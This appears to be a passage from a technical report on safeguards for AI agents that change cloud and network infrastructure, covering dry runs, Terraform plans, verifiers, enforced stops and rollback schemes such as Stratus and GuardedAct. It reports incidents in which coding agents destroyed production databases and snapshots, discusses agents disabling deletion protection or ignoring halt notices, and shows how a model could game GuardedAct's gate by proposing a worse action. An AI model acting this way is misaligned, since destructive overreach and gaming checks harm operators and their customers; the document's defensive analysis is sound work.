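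These tests support the basic mechanism but do not establish that it is reliable in production. The shared store's three members all ran on one computer, and the target was a mock written for the experiment. He and Yu did not test crashes, network splits or recovery from a backup. Carelessly restoring an old backup of the store could make used allowances look unused. Real cloud services may also process one request twice, so using an allowance once does not guarantee exactly one change.

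The gateway can't detect when two approvals are for the same job, so if the trusted service mistakenly approves the same removal twice, both approvals will work. Like the broker, the gateway doesn't check whether an approved action is safe. Under a deliberately lax policy, it executed an undesirable drain that had a valid grant.

An operator who looks for reused approvals may not find them in existing logs. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed agents' logs and found that the logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times. Shah and Kathrotia propose logging each approval's identifier and the number of times the agent has used it.

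### Two approved drains

In the example cluster, the service needs two of its three copies. Agent A asks to drain node-1, and agent B asks to drain node-2. Each request goes to a different engineer, who sees three healthy copies and correctly concludes that the service can spare one. If both drains run, the service is left with one copy, which is fewer than it needs.

He and Yu use a similar case to explain what KedgeFlow does not cover. One agent asks to drain node-1 and another asks to drain node-2. Both requests match their grants, and each agent uses its own allowance once. Draining node-1 doesn't change the record for node-2, so the expected version for node-2 is still correct. As with Alice's ticket, nothing checks the total.

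The disruption budget would stop this conflict if both agents used eviction requests, but not if they deleted the pods directly or switched the machines off through the cloud provider's API. The budget also covers only one cluster, and a service may have copies in several.

Adding "all three copies are healthy" to each approval's premises would help only if the system checked that fact and recorded the drain in one step. Otherwise, both checks could pass before either node went down, and both drains would proceed.

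Shared reservations would make the agents compete for the same spare capacity. Let *h* be the number of healthy copies that no planned operation has reserved. A drain that removes one copy may start only if

*h* − 1 ≥ 2.

At first *h* is 3, so agent A can reserve the copy on node-1, which lowers *h* to 2. Agent B's request would lower it to 1, so B has to wait, even though its approval is valid. The reservation system must check and update *h* in one step, or both agents could reserve the last spare copy.

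Agent A releases its reservation once a replacement is healthy. If the response to its drain is lost, the reservation has to stay until somebody finds out what happened, because node-1 may be down. The target also needs to check the number of available copies as it makes the change, since node-3 could crash after A has reserved capacity.

He and Yu did not build or test such reservations. For the reservations to work, the service's owner would have to state how many copies the service needs, and every agent, script and engineer able to take a copy down would have to use the reservations. An unresolved timeout on node-1 could also block urgent work on node-2 for a long time, so engineers would need a way to override the reservation. The override prompt should state that the service may be left with one copy.

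## Testing a change before it is applied

Software must work out that a deletion will leave only one copy running before an approval prompt can warn an engineer about it. The table lists the common ways to find out what a change will do, roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Test | What the software examines | A mistake it can catch | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and schema check | The file alone | A misspelled setting | A valid setting with the wrong value |
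| Server-side dry run | The request and the target's own rules | A change that an admission rule forbids | A software image that does not exist |
| Computed plan | The file and a record of what exists | The replacement of a database | Data that someone has loaded since |
| Simulation or copy | The behaviour of a stand-in | A service that fails to start | A failure under real load |
| Formal verification | A mathematical model of the system | A loop that appears only when a link fails | The loss of a property that nobody stated |

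### Syntax checks and dry runs

A syntax check confirms that a file is well formed, and a schema check confirms that each setting exists and has the right type of value. Passing both is weak evidence that a configuration is correct. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025), a model wrote configurations for a small network with a common data-centre layout. Only 33% had valid syntax at first, but the model used a checker's error messages to correct 87.5% of the errors within five tries, which would make about 92% of the files valid. Yet with only the checker to help it, the model produced no correct configurations, because it invented details of the existing network. Accuracy rose to 77% when the model also received a plain-language description of the relevant parts of that network. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only a dozen or so test cases,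 but a gap between 92% and zero is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A server-side dry run tests a change more thoroughly because it uses the target system's own checks. The Kubernetes API server puts a dry-run request through its usual stages and returns the finished record, with default values filled in, but does not store it (Kubernetes, 2019). An admission rule that requires at least two copies of a service will therefore also reject a dry run of a change from three copies to none.

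Some admission checks have side effects. Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design document for dry runs, gives the example of a quota check that also updates the remaining quota. The API server therefore accepts a dry run only if every admission program involved has declared that it will cause no side effects. As a result, the server can refuse an agent's dry run even when nothing is wrong with the change.

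In a dry run, the server doesn't store the record, so no controller acts on it. According to the documentation for Knative, a system for running applications on Kubernetes, a dry run starts no pods and contacts no external systems, so it can't reveal that a software image is missing. A dry run also doesn't include the effects of earlier dry runs. With three healthy copies, separate dry runs of draining node-1 and node-2 would both pass, because neither removes a copy.

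### A plan to destroy and recreate

Terraform's plan command compares a configuration file with the existing infrastructure and lists the operations needed to make them match. *Create a Terraform plan*, a tutorial by Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, says that the command changes no resources.

Suppose a security scan finds that a shop's order database is unencrypted. An agent changes one word in the Terraform file, setting "storage_encrypted" to true. The file passes its syntax and schema checks, and the edit looks like a plain improvement. But AWS cannot encrypt an existing database in place, so the plan, shortened here, is drastic:

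```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol "-/+" means that Terraform will destroy the database and then create a new one, which will be encrypted but empty. A reviewer who reads only the edit will probably approve it. The words "forces replacement" in the plan should prompt the reviewer to ask for a different approach, such as restoring a new database from an encrypted copy of a snapshot and moving the application to it.

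That line is easy to miss in a plan covering 60 resources, so a rule should look for it too. Terraform can export a plan as structured data, and an operator can write the rule in Rego, the language of a widely used policy checker called Open Policy Agent:

```rego
package terraform

deny contains msg if {
  some change in input.resource_changes
  change.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in change.change.actions
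  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [change.address])
}
```

The rule has to read the right part of the plan. *ARPaCCino* (2025) describes a system in which a model writes Rego rules. One example rule requires every virtual machine to have exactly four processor cores, and it reads the plan's "planned values", which describe the infrastructure after the change. A similar rule requiring encryption would find an encrypted database there and pass. It would miss the deletion, which appears only in the list of changes.

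A plan can also be out of date by the time Terraform applies it. HashiCorp distinguishes a speculative plan, which only describes what would happen, from a plan saved to a file to apply later. When Terraform applies a saved plan, it makes only the changes listed there, so it performs no unreviewed operations. But the list reflects the infrastructure as it was when Terraform made the plan.

Suppose an order database is new and empty, and a reviewer reasonably approves a saved Terraform plan that replaces it. A colleague then loads the customers' orders, and an hour later the pipeline applies the plan and destroys them. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its state file, the record of the resources it manages, has changed since the plan was made. Neither loading data nor editing a resource in the cloud's web console changes that file. Making a fresh plan just before applying it would normally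 reveal the console edit but not the orders, because plans don't show what a database contains. The pipeline would need a separate check, such as whether the database holds any rows.

A Terraform plan can be wrong if the state file is missing. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev had Claude Code use Terraform to set up a website on AWS. Without the state file, Terraform created duplicates of resources that already existed. Grigorev supplied the file during the clean-up, and the agent then ran Terraform's "destroy" operation. Because the file also covered another live site, the operation deleted both sites, including a database with 2.5 years of records and the database's snapshots. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. Grigorev now reviews every plan and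 runs destructive operations by hand.

### Simulations and copies

A plan lists operations but doesn't show how the system will behave after them. Engineers can check this by applying the change to a copy of the system. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes software that builds a copy of a network in containers, applies a model's proposed configuration and reports which interfaces are up, which devices have connected and whether selected endpoints can reach each other. The model uses the report to revise its proposal. The test could still miss a broken connection between two endpoints that weren't selected.

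*Aether* (2026) has agents choose tests to suit each change and run them on a "digital twin", a software representation of the network. After a request to withdraw one route, for example, an agent can check that the route is gone instead of testing every connection. This saves work, but an agent that has misunderstood the request may choose tests that confirm its misunderstanding.

Some database changes fail only on real data, so it is useful to test them on a copy of that data. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a service planned by Prisma, a database software company, that will copy a production database and try a change on the copy. But this can't reveal every problem. A change that locks the orders table for 40 seconds would make every customer who is checking out in production wait, but the test would miss this because nobody is using the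 copy.

Connections to outside services are also hard to test. A copy of the shop that can reach the real payment company might charge customers twice, and deleting the copy wouldn't undo a mistaken payment or email. Engineers usually connect the copy to a substitute instead, but then they can't test whether the real company will accept the new requests.

### Verifying a network

Testing a change on a copy of the system covers only the conditions that somebody tries. A formal verifier checks a mathematical model instead, and can cover every case the model includes.

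Suppose traffic for a payments server goes from router A to router B and then to router C, which is connected to the server. An agent adds a rule on B that sends this traffic back to A. Each router's file is valid, but the packets now circle between A and B. To find the fault, a verifier draws a graph for the server's address, with an arrow from each router to the next one on the route. It can then check three properties:

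- *Reachability:* the arrows from A lead to the server.
- *Absence of loops:* no sequence of arrows returns to a router it has already passed.
- *Isolation:* no path leads to the server from a forbidden place, such as the guest Wi-Fi.

Routers often choose their routes by exchanging messages, so the verifier must first work out which routes they will choose. Batfish, a tool that many current studies use, does this by simulation. Minesweeper, which Ryan Beckett and colleagues published in 2017, uses logic to cover many conditions at once, including link failures and different announcements from neighbouring networks. It translates the configuration files into a formula *N*, which describes every stable state that the routing could settle into. To check a property *P*, an SMT solver, the kind of program that Progent uses to compare policies, looks for a state that satisfies

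*N* ∧ ¬*P*.

The solver searches for a stable state in which the routers follow their configurations but the property fails. If it finds one, the engineer gets a counterexample, for instance that losing the link between B and C cuts off the payments server. If none exists, the property holds in every stable state of the model. Beckett and colleagues checked four properties on 152 networks belonging to a large cloud provider and found 120 violations.

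VeriFlow, which Ahmed Khurshid and colleagues presented in 2013, sits between the controller of a software-defined network and its devices. When the controller sends a new forwarding rule, VeriFlow works out which packets the rule could affect, updates the forwarding graphs for those packets and checks the graphs before the rule reaches the device. This process typically took hundreds of microseconds. Because VeriFlow checks the rules themselves, it can catch a bad rule that a faulty controller produced from a correct configuration.

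Both methods depend on how well the model matches the real network, and equipment sometimes behaves in ways the model omits. Minesweeper's formula also leaves out the moments before routing settles. Bilal and colleagues point out that moving to a correct configuration can temporarily break the network. For example, the old configuration might send traffic from router A through router B to a server, while the new one sends it from B through A. Both are correct, but if B changes first, the routers send traffic back and forth in a loop. Changing A first avoids the loop, so a verifier needs to check the intermediate stages as well as the result.

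### Pairing models with verifiers

Small mistakes in router configurations can have large effects. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) built 231 faulty networks with 20 to 754 devices. The faults touched 0.44% of the configuration lines on average, but in the worst case they changed half of the network's checked properties. Nine models each tried to repair the faults without seeing a verifier's results. The best, GPT-5.2, fully repaired only 25.5% of the networks. Claude Opus 4.5 fully repaired 24.3% and broke fewer working properties.

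In the follow-up study *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) let agents edit the files in stages and consult a Batfish-based verifier as they worked. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* tested a similar arrangement on 186 Terraform tasks for AWS, with up to three retries. All the models tested are small or now dated.

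| Task and model | Measure | Without verifier feedback | With verifier feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routers, GPT-5 mini | Properties restored | 45.2% | 40.8% |
| Routers, GPT-5 mini | Properties newly broken | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Routers, Qwen3.5-9B | Properties restored | 18.6% | 20.0% |
| Routers, Qwen3.5-9B | Properties newly broken | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Terraform, GPT-4o | Tasks passed | 70.4% | 84.4% |
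| Terraform, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Tasks passed | 45.7% | 62.9% |

For routers, the percentages are shares of all the properties that were broken at the start or that the agent broke. Feedback made both models safer, but GPT-5 mini restored fewer properties with it, probably because it became more cautious. When GPT-5 mini received all the network's files at the start instead of fetching them one by one, it restored 49.1% and still broke only 1.3%.

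The router agents had an advantage that a real operator would lack. Their verifier checked the same properties that determined their final score, which Protogeros and colleagues had extracted from a correct version of each network. An operator with a broken network may have no correct version to consult, and would have to specify the properties themselves. If nobody has specified that the guest Wi-Fi must not reach the payments server, a verifier will approve a repair that connects them.

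Even with this advantage, the agents broke some properties that had held before, because they could submit a repair despite the verifier's warning. The software also submitted an agent's unfinished work if it ran out of steps. An operator could instead use the verifier to block any configuration that breaks a stated property. That would stop these regressions, but it would also block some repairs that do more good than harm.

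In the Terraform study, each file had to pass validation, then produce a plan, then meet a written policy for the task. Feedback cut GPT-4o's validation failures from 27 to 8 and its planning failures from 19 to 7. Policy failures rose from 9 to 14, mainly because more files reached that check. When the model could also read the policy, policy failures fell to 3 and the overall pass rate reached 93.0%. Most of the 14 policy failures therefore came from requirements the model had not seen, so operators should give an agent the text of their rules as well as enforcing them.

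These tests went no further than the plan. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a file that passes its static checks but fails when the cloud tries to create the machine, because it refers to an outdated machine image. The paper's system, IaCGen, therefore deploys each template and returns any errors to the model. This raised the deployment rate, but *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) notes that the templates met users' intentions and security needs far less often than they deployed successfully. In *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks*, Hossain and Aljoby (2026) consider it an open question which properties software can guarantee before deployment and which need evidence from the running network.

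### A preview that erased a database

A test can do damage if it runs against the wrong system. On 28 July 2026, a developer let Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, repair the database of a personal project. According to the developer's Reddit post, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, the agent wiped the entire database within ten minutes. The entry's summary says that the developer had given the agent access to production, and that most of the content was later recovered or rebuilt.

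The agent had run "prisma migrate diff", a command that compares two versions of a database's structure and prints the differences. To construct one version, Prisma can replay the project's past changes in a disposable "shadow database". The agent supplied the production database's address as the shadow database's address. Madden explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, and Prisma's documentation warned against using the real database's address.

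All 22 tables lost their data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, adds that Prisma then rebuilt the tables from an outdated folder of changes, so two newer tables disappeared. The agent noticed the damage and told the developer. These details come mainly from the developer, and no independent investigation has confirmed them, but they are consistent with how Prisma worked.

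Antipov recommends a dry run and a review of the plan before such commands, but this command was already a preview, so another of the same kind would not have helped. The agent could have compared the two structures correctly and still destroyed the data, because the mistake was about which database was disposable. A credential that worked only on a test database would have prevented the loss.

Madden's article promotes Prisma 8, which removes the shadow database and computes changes by comparing two recorded versions offline. It also labels each operation, so a reviewer or rule can find the destructive ones. Each database carries a marker of its current version, and Prisma 8 rejects a change written for a different version. Madden's claim that this stops a change sent to the wrong address is too broad, because test and production databases often have the same structure, and the marker would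 then match both. To distinguish them, a tool has to check a separate label for each environment, which the agent must not be able to edit.

### Staged rollout

Some faults appear only under real use and load. In a staged rollout, operators apply a change to a small part of the live system, called a canary, and compare it with the rest before continuing. If the canary's errors or delays rise too far, the operators stop the rollout or let software reverse it. For a service with 20 copies, the first stage might update one copy and send it 5% of the traffic, so a bad release would affect about 5% of requests.

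The canary has to run long enough to meet the fault. If a bug affects one request in 10,000 and the canary handles 5,000 requests, the chance that it never meets the bug is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 61%.

Some faults take time to show up, even if a test sends plenty of traffic. A slow memory leak may take days to cause trouble, and an error in a monthly billing job won't appear until the job runs.

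Other faults appear only when the change has spread. Suppose each of the 20 copies opens 20 connections, 400 in total, to a database that accepts 500. A new release opens 30 connections per copy. The canary looks healthy because one updated copy raises the total only to 410, but 11 updated copies raise it to 510, and the database begins to refuse connections. Operators therefore need to monitor the database as well as the updated copies at every stage.

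A staged rollout doesn't help when a change can't be tried on a small part of the system first. Deleting the only order database, for example, affects every customer at once. A change to one router may look small but redirect traffic across the whole network, as the large effects of small faults in Protogeros and colleagues' benchmark suggest. And if the first stage sends some customers' data to the wrong company, stopping the rollout protects the other customers but doesn't recover the data.

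## Limiting and undoing damage

If a wrong action gets past the policy check, the reviewer and every test, the harm depends on whether anyone can reverse the action and on its blast radius, the set of services, data and users it could harm. Operators decide much of this before the agent starts work.

### Limits set in advance

The firmest way to limit damage is to give the agent a credential that works only within a set boundary. If a company keeps test and production systems in separate cloud accounts and gives the agent a credential only for testing, a mistake by the agent could destroy every test server without affecting a customer. PocketOS's token also worked in production. A company can also divide production into independent copies with separate credentials. With ten copies, for example, a wrong deletion affects about a tenth of its customers. This protection fails if the copies share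 something the agent can edit, such as their DNS settings.

Rate limits on changes give people time to react. If an agent can change at most two routers a minute and the operators take 15 minutes to notice a problem and stop it, a bad change reaches about 30 routers instead of the whole network. A rate limit does not protect against a single large mistake, such as deleting the only order database.

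Many platforms offer deletion protection, a setting that makes the platform refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off. This stops an agent from deleting the wrong database by accident. But an agent that treats the refusal as an obstacle may turn the setting off and try again, so its role should not include permission to change that setting.

With delayed deletion, a platform accepts a deletion request but keeps the data for a while. Railway now keeps it for 48 hours when the request comes through its API. The reason, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, is that a person hesitates before a bad command, while an agent "calls the next tool". The delay protects data but not availability, since an application that loses its storage volume will probably fail immediately. It also helps only if someone notices in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume on Friday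 evening, the 48 hours run out on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. A command that empties every table in a database doesn't trigger the delay, because it leaves the volume in place.

Backups can restore what an agent destroys, if the agent can't reach them. When Claude Code destroyed Grigorev's websites, it also destroyed the database's snapshots. A safer arrangement keeps copies in a separate account, where the backup program can add new copies but can't delete or overwrite old ones. A shop that restores from a nightly backup can still lose almost a day of orders, and a backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work.

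### What a stop has to cover

When someone notices an agent partway through a series of harmful changes, asking it to stop may not be enough, so operators also need a stop that software enforces. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents checking a server's health received a halt notice, either in a command's output or in the conversation. The notice always arrived before the agents had finished the task, so the pressure to finish could compete with the instruction to stop.

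An enforced stop has to apply to more than the model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) says that once the surrounding software accepts a stop, it should start no new tools, send no new requests to the model, close open approval requests and stop any helper agents. It should also later give the model a true account of what happened. In the software the paper examined, when a stop closed an approval request, the model received the message "denied, do not retry". If the work resumed, the agent might avoid a good repair that nobody had rejected.

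Cancelling an agent's credential can be too slow a way to stop it if systems accept the credential until it expires. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a kill switch that the authorisation software checks before every action, so activating it blocks the agent's next action. The check has to be fast because it runs on every request.

Cancelling an agent's run may not stop an action already under way. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source setups: LangGraph in Python and JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small scripted programs instead of models to isolate the frameworks' behaviour. In all five Python setups, a tool running on a separate thread completed its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph,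 this happened even without a separate thread. Some frameworks also let actions finish after reporting a timeout.

Pausing for approval had a similar gap. If a plan contained two parallel branches, one waiting for approval and the other making a change, the change went ahead during the pause, and rejecting the plan afterwards did not undo it. All five setups that ask for approval before acting did this. With four live models in LangGraph, it happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. However, Khan chose tasks likely to trigger it, and on ordinary customer-service tasks the models mostly made their changes one at a time.

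Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a gateway outside the framework that must release every action before it happens. When an operator cancels a run, SoundGate drops any actions it is holding for that run and refuses any that arrive later, including those from a leftover thread. None of the 1,200 runs routed through SoundGate made a change during the pause, and each write took about a millisecond longer.

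Whether a stop covers a request "already sent" therefore depends on how far it has got. SoundGate can refuse a deletion the agent has issued until the gateway releases it to the cloud. After that, only the cloud can cancel it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists effects that no stop can undo, including sent messages, payments and changed records. It also notes that stopping an agent may require action in several places run by different companies, since shutting down the model's servers leaves earlier tool calls in progress.

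In Kubernetes, if an agent has already changed a service's record from three copies to none, stopping the agent doesn't stop the controller, which will keep removing pods until someone corrects the record. Stopping an agent partway through a drain also leaves node-1 closed to new pods, and the cluster stays short of capacity until someone reopens the node.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

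Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, sort the effects of an agent's tools by whether someone can reverse them, compensate for them or do neither. Applied to infrastructure, the classes look like this:

| Class | What recovery involves | Infrastructure examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restoring a recorded earlier state | Changing a firewall rule, closing a node to new pods, reducing the number of copies |
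| Open to compensation | Taking a new action that offsets the first | Evicting a pod (a replacement starts, but unfinished work is lost), changing a password (every program needs the new one), creating unneeded servers (someone can delete them, but the bill remains) |
| Irreversible | Limiting the consequences | Deleting a disk that has no backup, destroying the only copy of an encryption key, exposing customers' data |

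Whether an action is reversible can change with time and preparation. Deleting a Railway volume is reversible for 48 hours and may be irreversible afterwards. A firewall rule can be changed back, but that doesn't undo the exposure of any data that leaked while the wrong rule was in force.

Before undoing an action, an agent has to know whether it happened. UndoBench tests this by running a task normally and then repeating it so that the server makes the change but its confirmation never arrives. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. On tasks they could do normally, they handled the lost confirmation correctly only 46.7% of the time. Simply retrying duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials. Larger commercial models also did much worse at recovering than at the task itself.

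The server made the biggest difference to whether retries caused duplicates. On three of the 12 tasks, it recognised idempotency keys, which mark a repeated request as the same one, and agents that used them recovered every time without duplicates. Retries also caused no duplicates on a cloud task, a database task and a Git task that lacked this support, because a repeat either overwrote the same state or violated a database rule. On five tasks with no protection, every retry produced a duplicate.

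Sah and colleagues also tried a recovery method that kept its own journal of changes. It recovered 43.9% of the time, hardly better than the 42.8% for plain retries, because the journal recorded what the agent had sent, not whether the server had acted on it. An undo system that relies only on the agent's journal could therefore try to restore a setting that had never changed, or miss one that had.

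### Rollback and compensation

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state, and rollback returns the system to it. Rolling back a configuration is usually simple, but rolling back a database also removes everything written since the snapshot. If an agent damages a shop's order records at 2:00 and someone restores the 1:55 snapshot at 2:40, the shop loses 45 minutes of orders unless it can replay them from another source. Restoring only the damaged records avoids that loss, but someone first has to identify them.

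Compensation works through a list of offsetting actions. Suppose an agent moves a service to a new database in four steps: create the database, copy the data, switch the service over and delete the old database. If the switch fails, the agent points the service back to the old database and then deletes the new one. The agent should delete the old database last, and only after the new one has worked for a while, because it can't reverse that deletion without a backup. *Mnemosyne* (2026) distinguishes compensation that developers register in advance for expected failures from repairs that software has to construct after unexpected ones.

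An earlier proposal tried to get undo actions from the model itself. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argue that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than the code that produces it. Their system therefore runs the action first and lets the user keep or undo the result. It handles three kinds of action:

- *API calls.* The system looks for a matching undo call in a table. If there is none, it asks the model to write one and records whether it worked. Developers can fill in the table beforehand and restrict the agent to calls listed there.
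- *Databases.* The system either asks the model for a reversing command or holds the database transaction open until the user accepts the result. The database guarantees the second kind of undo, but holding the transaction open can make other users wait.
- *Files.* The system again asks the model for a reversing command, or keeps earlier versions in Git.

For databases and files, GoEX can test a model-written undo in a container before relying on it. The database test runs on a small imitation database that the model also creates, so a single misunderstanding by the model could affect the command, its undo and the test.

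Patil and colleagues accept that some actions can't be undone. For those, they limit the agent's access instead, for example by letting it read email but not send it. Their prototype uses simple text matching on the user's request to decide which services' credentials the agent gets. They describe a design but don't report how often its undo actions work. They let the model be wrong about an undo "at most once", which may be acceptable for a chat message but not for a production database.

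### Confirmed commit

Network engineers have long had an undo that works even when nobody can reach the device. An engineer who configures a router remotely can cut off their own connection with one wrong rule and then be unable to send the correction. NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network devices, deals with this through the "confirmed commit", defined in RFC 6241 (2011):

1. The engineer or agent sends a new configuration and marks the commit as needing confirmation.
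2. The device applies the configuration and starts a timer, which runs for ten minutes by default.
3. If a second, confirming commit arrives in time, the change becomes permanent.
4. If none arrives, the device must restore the earlier configuration, as RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) quotes the standard.

The device also reverts the change immediately if the session that made it ends, unless the sender marked the commit as persistent. A persistent commit survives a lost connection and can then be abandoned only by letting the timer run out or sending a cancel command, as Kent explains in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*. Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* notes that the automatic rollback restores access after a change that locks the operator out.

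Automatically rolling back unconfirmed changes suits agents well. If the agent crashes, loses its connection or runs out of time before confirming a change, the router returns to a configuration that worked. With most other designs, someone has to notice the fault and start the rollback.

The rollback timer offers no protection if the agent confirms its changes automatically. Suppose an agent's new rule blocks traffic to the payments server but leaves its own connection intact. If the agent confirms because it can still reach the router, the bad rule becomes permanent. A separate program should test the payments server from where customers connect and send the confirmation only if the test passes. Shortening the timer from the ten-minute default to two minutes would also reduce the time customers might be unable to pay, while leaving enough time for most such tests.

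A change that spans several routers is harder to undo safely. Each router has its own timer, so one may revert before another and briefly create a routing loop.

### Stratus and its no-regression rule

Stratus, the agent with the highest repair rate in SREGym, applies a similar idea to cluster repairs. It keeps a repair only if it leaves the system no worse than before. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) call this rule "transactional no-regression" in *STRATUS*.

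They first give each state *s* of the system a severity:

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|.

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service guarantees and |*L*| the number of unhealthy nodes. The positive weights *w* set how much each counts. A total crash has infinite severity.

Before a repair, Stratus records the starting state, *s*_pre. It then runs a limited number of commands and measures the new state, *s*_post. It keeps the repair if the system has not crashed and

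*μ*(*s*_post) ≤ *μ*(*s*_pre).

Stratus undoes the whole repair if the severity ends higher than it started. In one of the paper's examples, draining a node raises the severity from 12 to 18 while pods are moving and then lowers it to 9, so Stratus keeps the change. In another, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so Stratus restores the original state, with severity 15.

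Chen and colleagues prove that if the severity is *b* at the start, it is never above *b* after a completed repair or undo. Each repair either ends no higher than it began or returns to where it began, so no sequence of repairs can end above *b*. The proof needs three assumptions:

- *One writer at a time.* Only one agent may change the system, and nothing else may change it in ways that affect the severity.
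- *Faithful undo.* Undoing a repair restores the recorded state exactly.
- *A bounded repair.* Each attempt has a maximum number of commands, which Chen and colleagues set at 20.

To support the second assumption, Stratus saves each change and the state before it on a stack, then undoes the changes in reverse order. It rejects changes it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

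In the main tests, Stratus ran on GPT-4o, which is now long out of date. It repaired 9 of 13 problems (69%) in AIOpsLab and 9 of 18 (50%) in ITBench, while the next best agents repaired 46.2% and 9.2%, respectively. Eight of the nine ITBench repairs came from restarting pods, a shortcut that benchmark allowed.

A comparison on the 13 AIOpsLab problems isolates the value of undo:

| Version of Stratus | Problems repaired | Average time |
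|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts, with undo between them | 9 | 812 seconds |

Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the difference between three and nine is large. Retrying without first undoing the failed repair helped with only one more problem, probably because each failure left the system harder to fix.

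The guarantee still allows severity to rise during a repair. Chen and colleagues call those intermediate states "hidden" because other agents don't see them, but customers can still lose a service for five minutes during a failed repair, even if Stratus then restores it perfectly. With up to nine retries, those interruptions could add up.

The severity score also leaves out some of the worst outcomes. If an agent opens a firewall to the whole internet or deletes backups, the alert may clear and every node may stay healthy, so the rule would keep the change. An operator would need to block such actions separately.

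The assumptions are also hard to meet in production. Stratus's lock restricts its own agents but not a human engineer or another company's software. If traffic falls in the evening, alerts may clear on their own, and Stratus might keep a useless or harmful change. If the original fault gets worse during a good repair, Stratus might undo the repair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that undoing a change exactly is difficult when an application stores its own data or interacts with outside services.

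### GuardedAct's rollback-confidence score

Stratus makes a change before judging it. GuardedAct tries to estimate the damage beforehand. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, have a language model suggest several repairs, run each in a simplified copy of the system and calculate a "rollback confidence":

*RC* = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*).

*B* estimates the repair's blast radius. GuardedAct finds every service within three links of the target, multiplies each service's share of traffic by the fraction of the simulation in which it was badly slowed or produced many more errors, and adds up the results. *B*max is the largest *B* among the repairs suggested for the same incident. *r* is a score from 0 to 1 for how easily someone can reverse that kind of action. Cai and colleagues set these values using 30 past recoveries they had labelled by hand.

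GuardedAct runs the repair automatically if *RC* is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. For a configuration rollback, *r* is 0.90. Even if it has the largest blast radius of all the suggestions,

*RC* = 1 − 1 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.90,

so it runs automatically. For a restart, *r* is 0.10. With half the largest blast radius,

*RC* = 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.55,

so a person has to review it.

Rearranging the formula gives the largest relative blast radius at which each kind of action still runs automatically:

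| Action | *r* | Runs automatically if *B* / *B*max is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | 1 (always) |
| Rate limiting | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Drain | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.44 |

Cai and colleagues injected each of five kinds of fault 100 times into a test social network with 30 pods. They compared GuardedAct with a model that acts directly, a fixed set of rules, and the same model restricted to typed actions but not using the simulation.

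| Result | Direct model | Fixed rules | Typed actions | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Previously healthy services harmed | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Attempted rollbacks that succeeded | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

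Typed actions alone removed more than half of the harm that GuardedAct removed. The remaining improvement is harder to attribute, because GuardedAct sent 35% of its actions to a person for review and the other systems had no human reviewer. Cai and colleagues don't explain how these reviews worked, and recovery took about a minute on average, which would give a real engineer little time to read and approve anything.

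The scoring formula has a more serious flaw. *B* counts only in comparison with the other suggestions for the same incident, so the least bad of several dangerous actions can pass. Suppose the model suggests only one repair, a restart with *B* = 2. Since it is the only suggestion, *B*/*B*max is 1 and *RC* is 0.10, so a person reviews it. Now suppose the model also suggests a disastrous repair with *B* = 5. The restart's relative blast radius falls to 0.4, its *RC* rises to

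1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64,

and GuardedAct runs it automatically. The restart is exactly as dangerous as before. The model whose suggestions the gate is supposed to check can thus get one approved by adding a worse one, whether by accident or because of a prompt injection.

The score also doesn't distinguish serious incidents from trivial ones. Two restarts with blast radii of 5 and 2 get the same scores as two with radii of 0.05 and 0.02. Configuration rollbacks always pass at the default threshold, even if the older configuration is incompatible with the current database and would bring down the shop.

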